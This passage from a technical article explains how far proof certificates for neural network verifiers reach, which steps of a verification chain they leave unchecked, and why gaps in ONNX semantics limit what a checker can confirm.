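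Certificates don't yet cover most of the methods that win competitions. Marabou's certificates support several piecewise-linear activation functions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* leaves support for abstract interpretation, which includes many bound propagation methods, to future work. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer have proposed a certificate format that different verifiers could share. In 2026, the competition's organisers still described requiring certificates as a long-term goal.

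### Do certificates cover the rest of the chain?

A certificate for the last problem in a chain doesn't show that the earlier steps were correct. To certify the whole chain, a checker would also have to confirm the following:

| Step | What the checker would have to confirm |
|---|---|
| Folding a normalisation | the new weights match the formula |
| Shrinking with REDNet | every deleted or merged neuron is stable, and the new matrices are correct |
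| Merging neurons into an abstraction | the merged weights can only push the output in the safe direction |
| Cutting a network in two | both proofs use the same set S at the cut |
| Splitting the input region | the pieces cover the whole region |

Most of these checks are simple arithmetic. Checking stability takes more work because each claim that a neuron is stable needs its own proof. Elboher and colleagues' work on abstraction-based proof production (2025) covers one row of the table by certifying separately that the smaller network has the property and that it is a valid abstraction of the original. The other steps don't seem to have comparable certificates yet.

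Philipp shows how much of a chain one can check when the final tool is a general logic solver. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed the specifications. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers in its main test and checked the last translation step for each. Philipp also found a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one given to the solver.

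A neural network verifier's certificate starts from the equations that the verifier built from the ONNX file. If the verifier misread a pooling layer, the certificate could pass every check and still describe a different network. To catch this, a checker would need an exact definition of each ONNX operation, which ONNX doesn't have.
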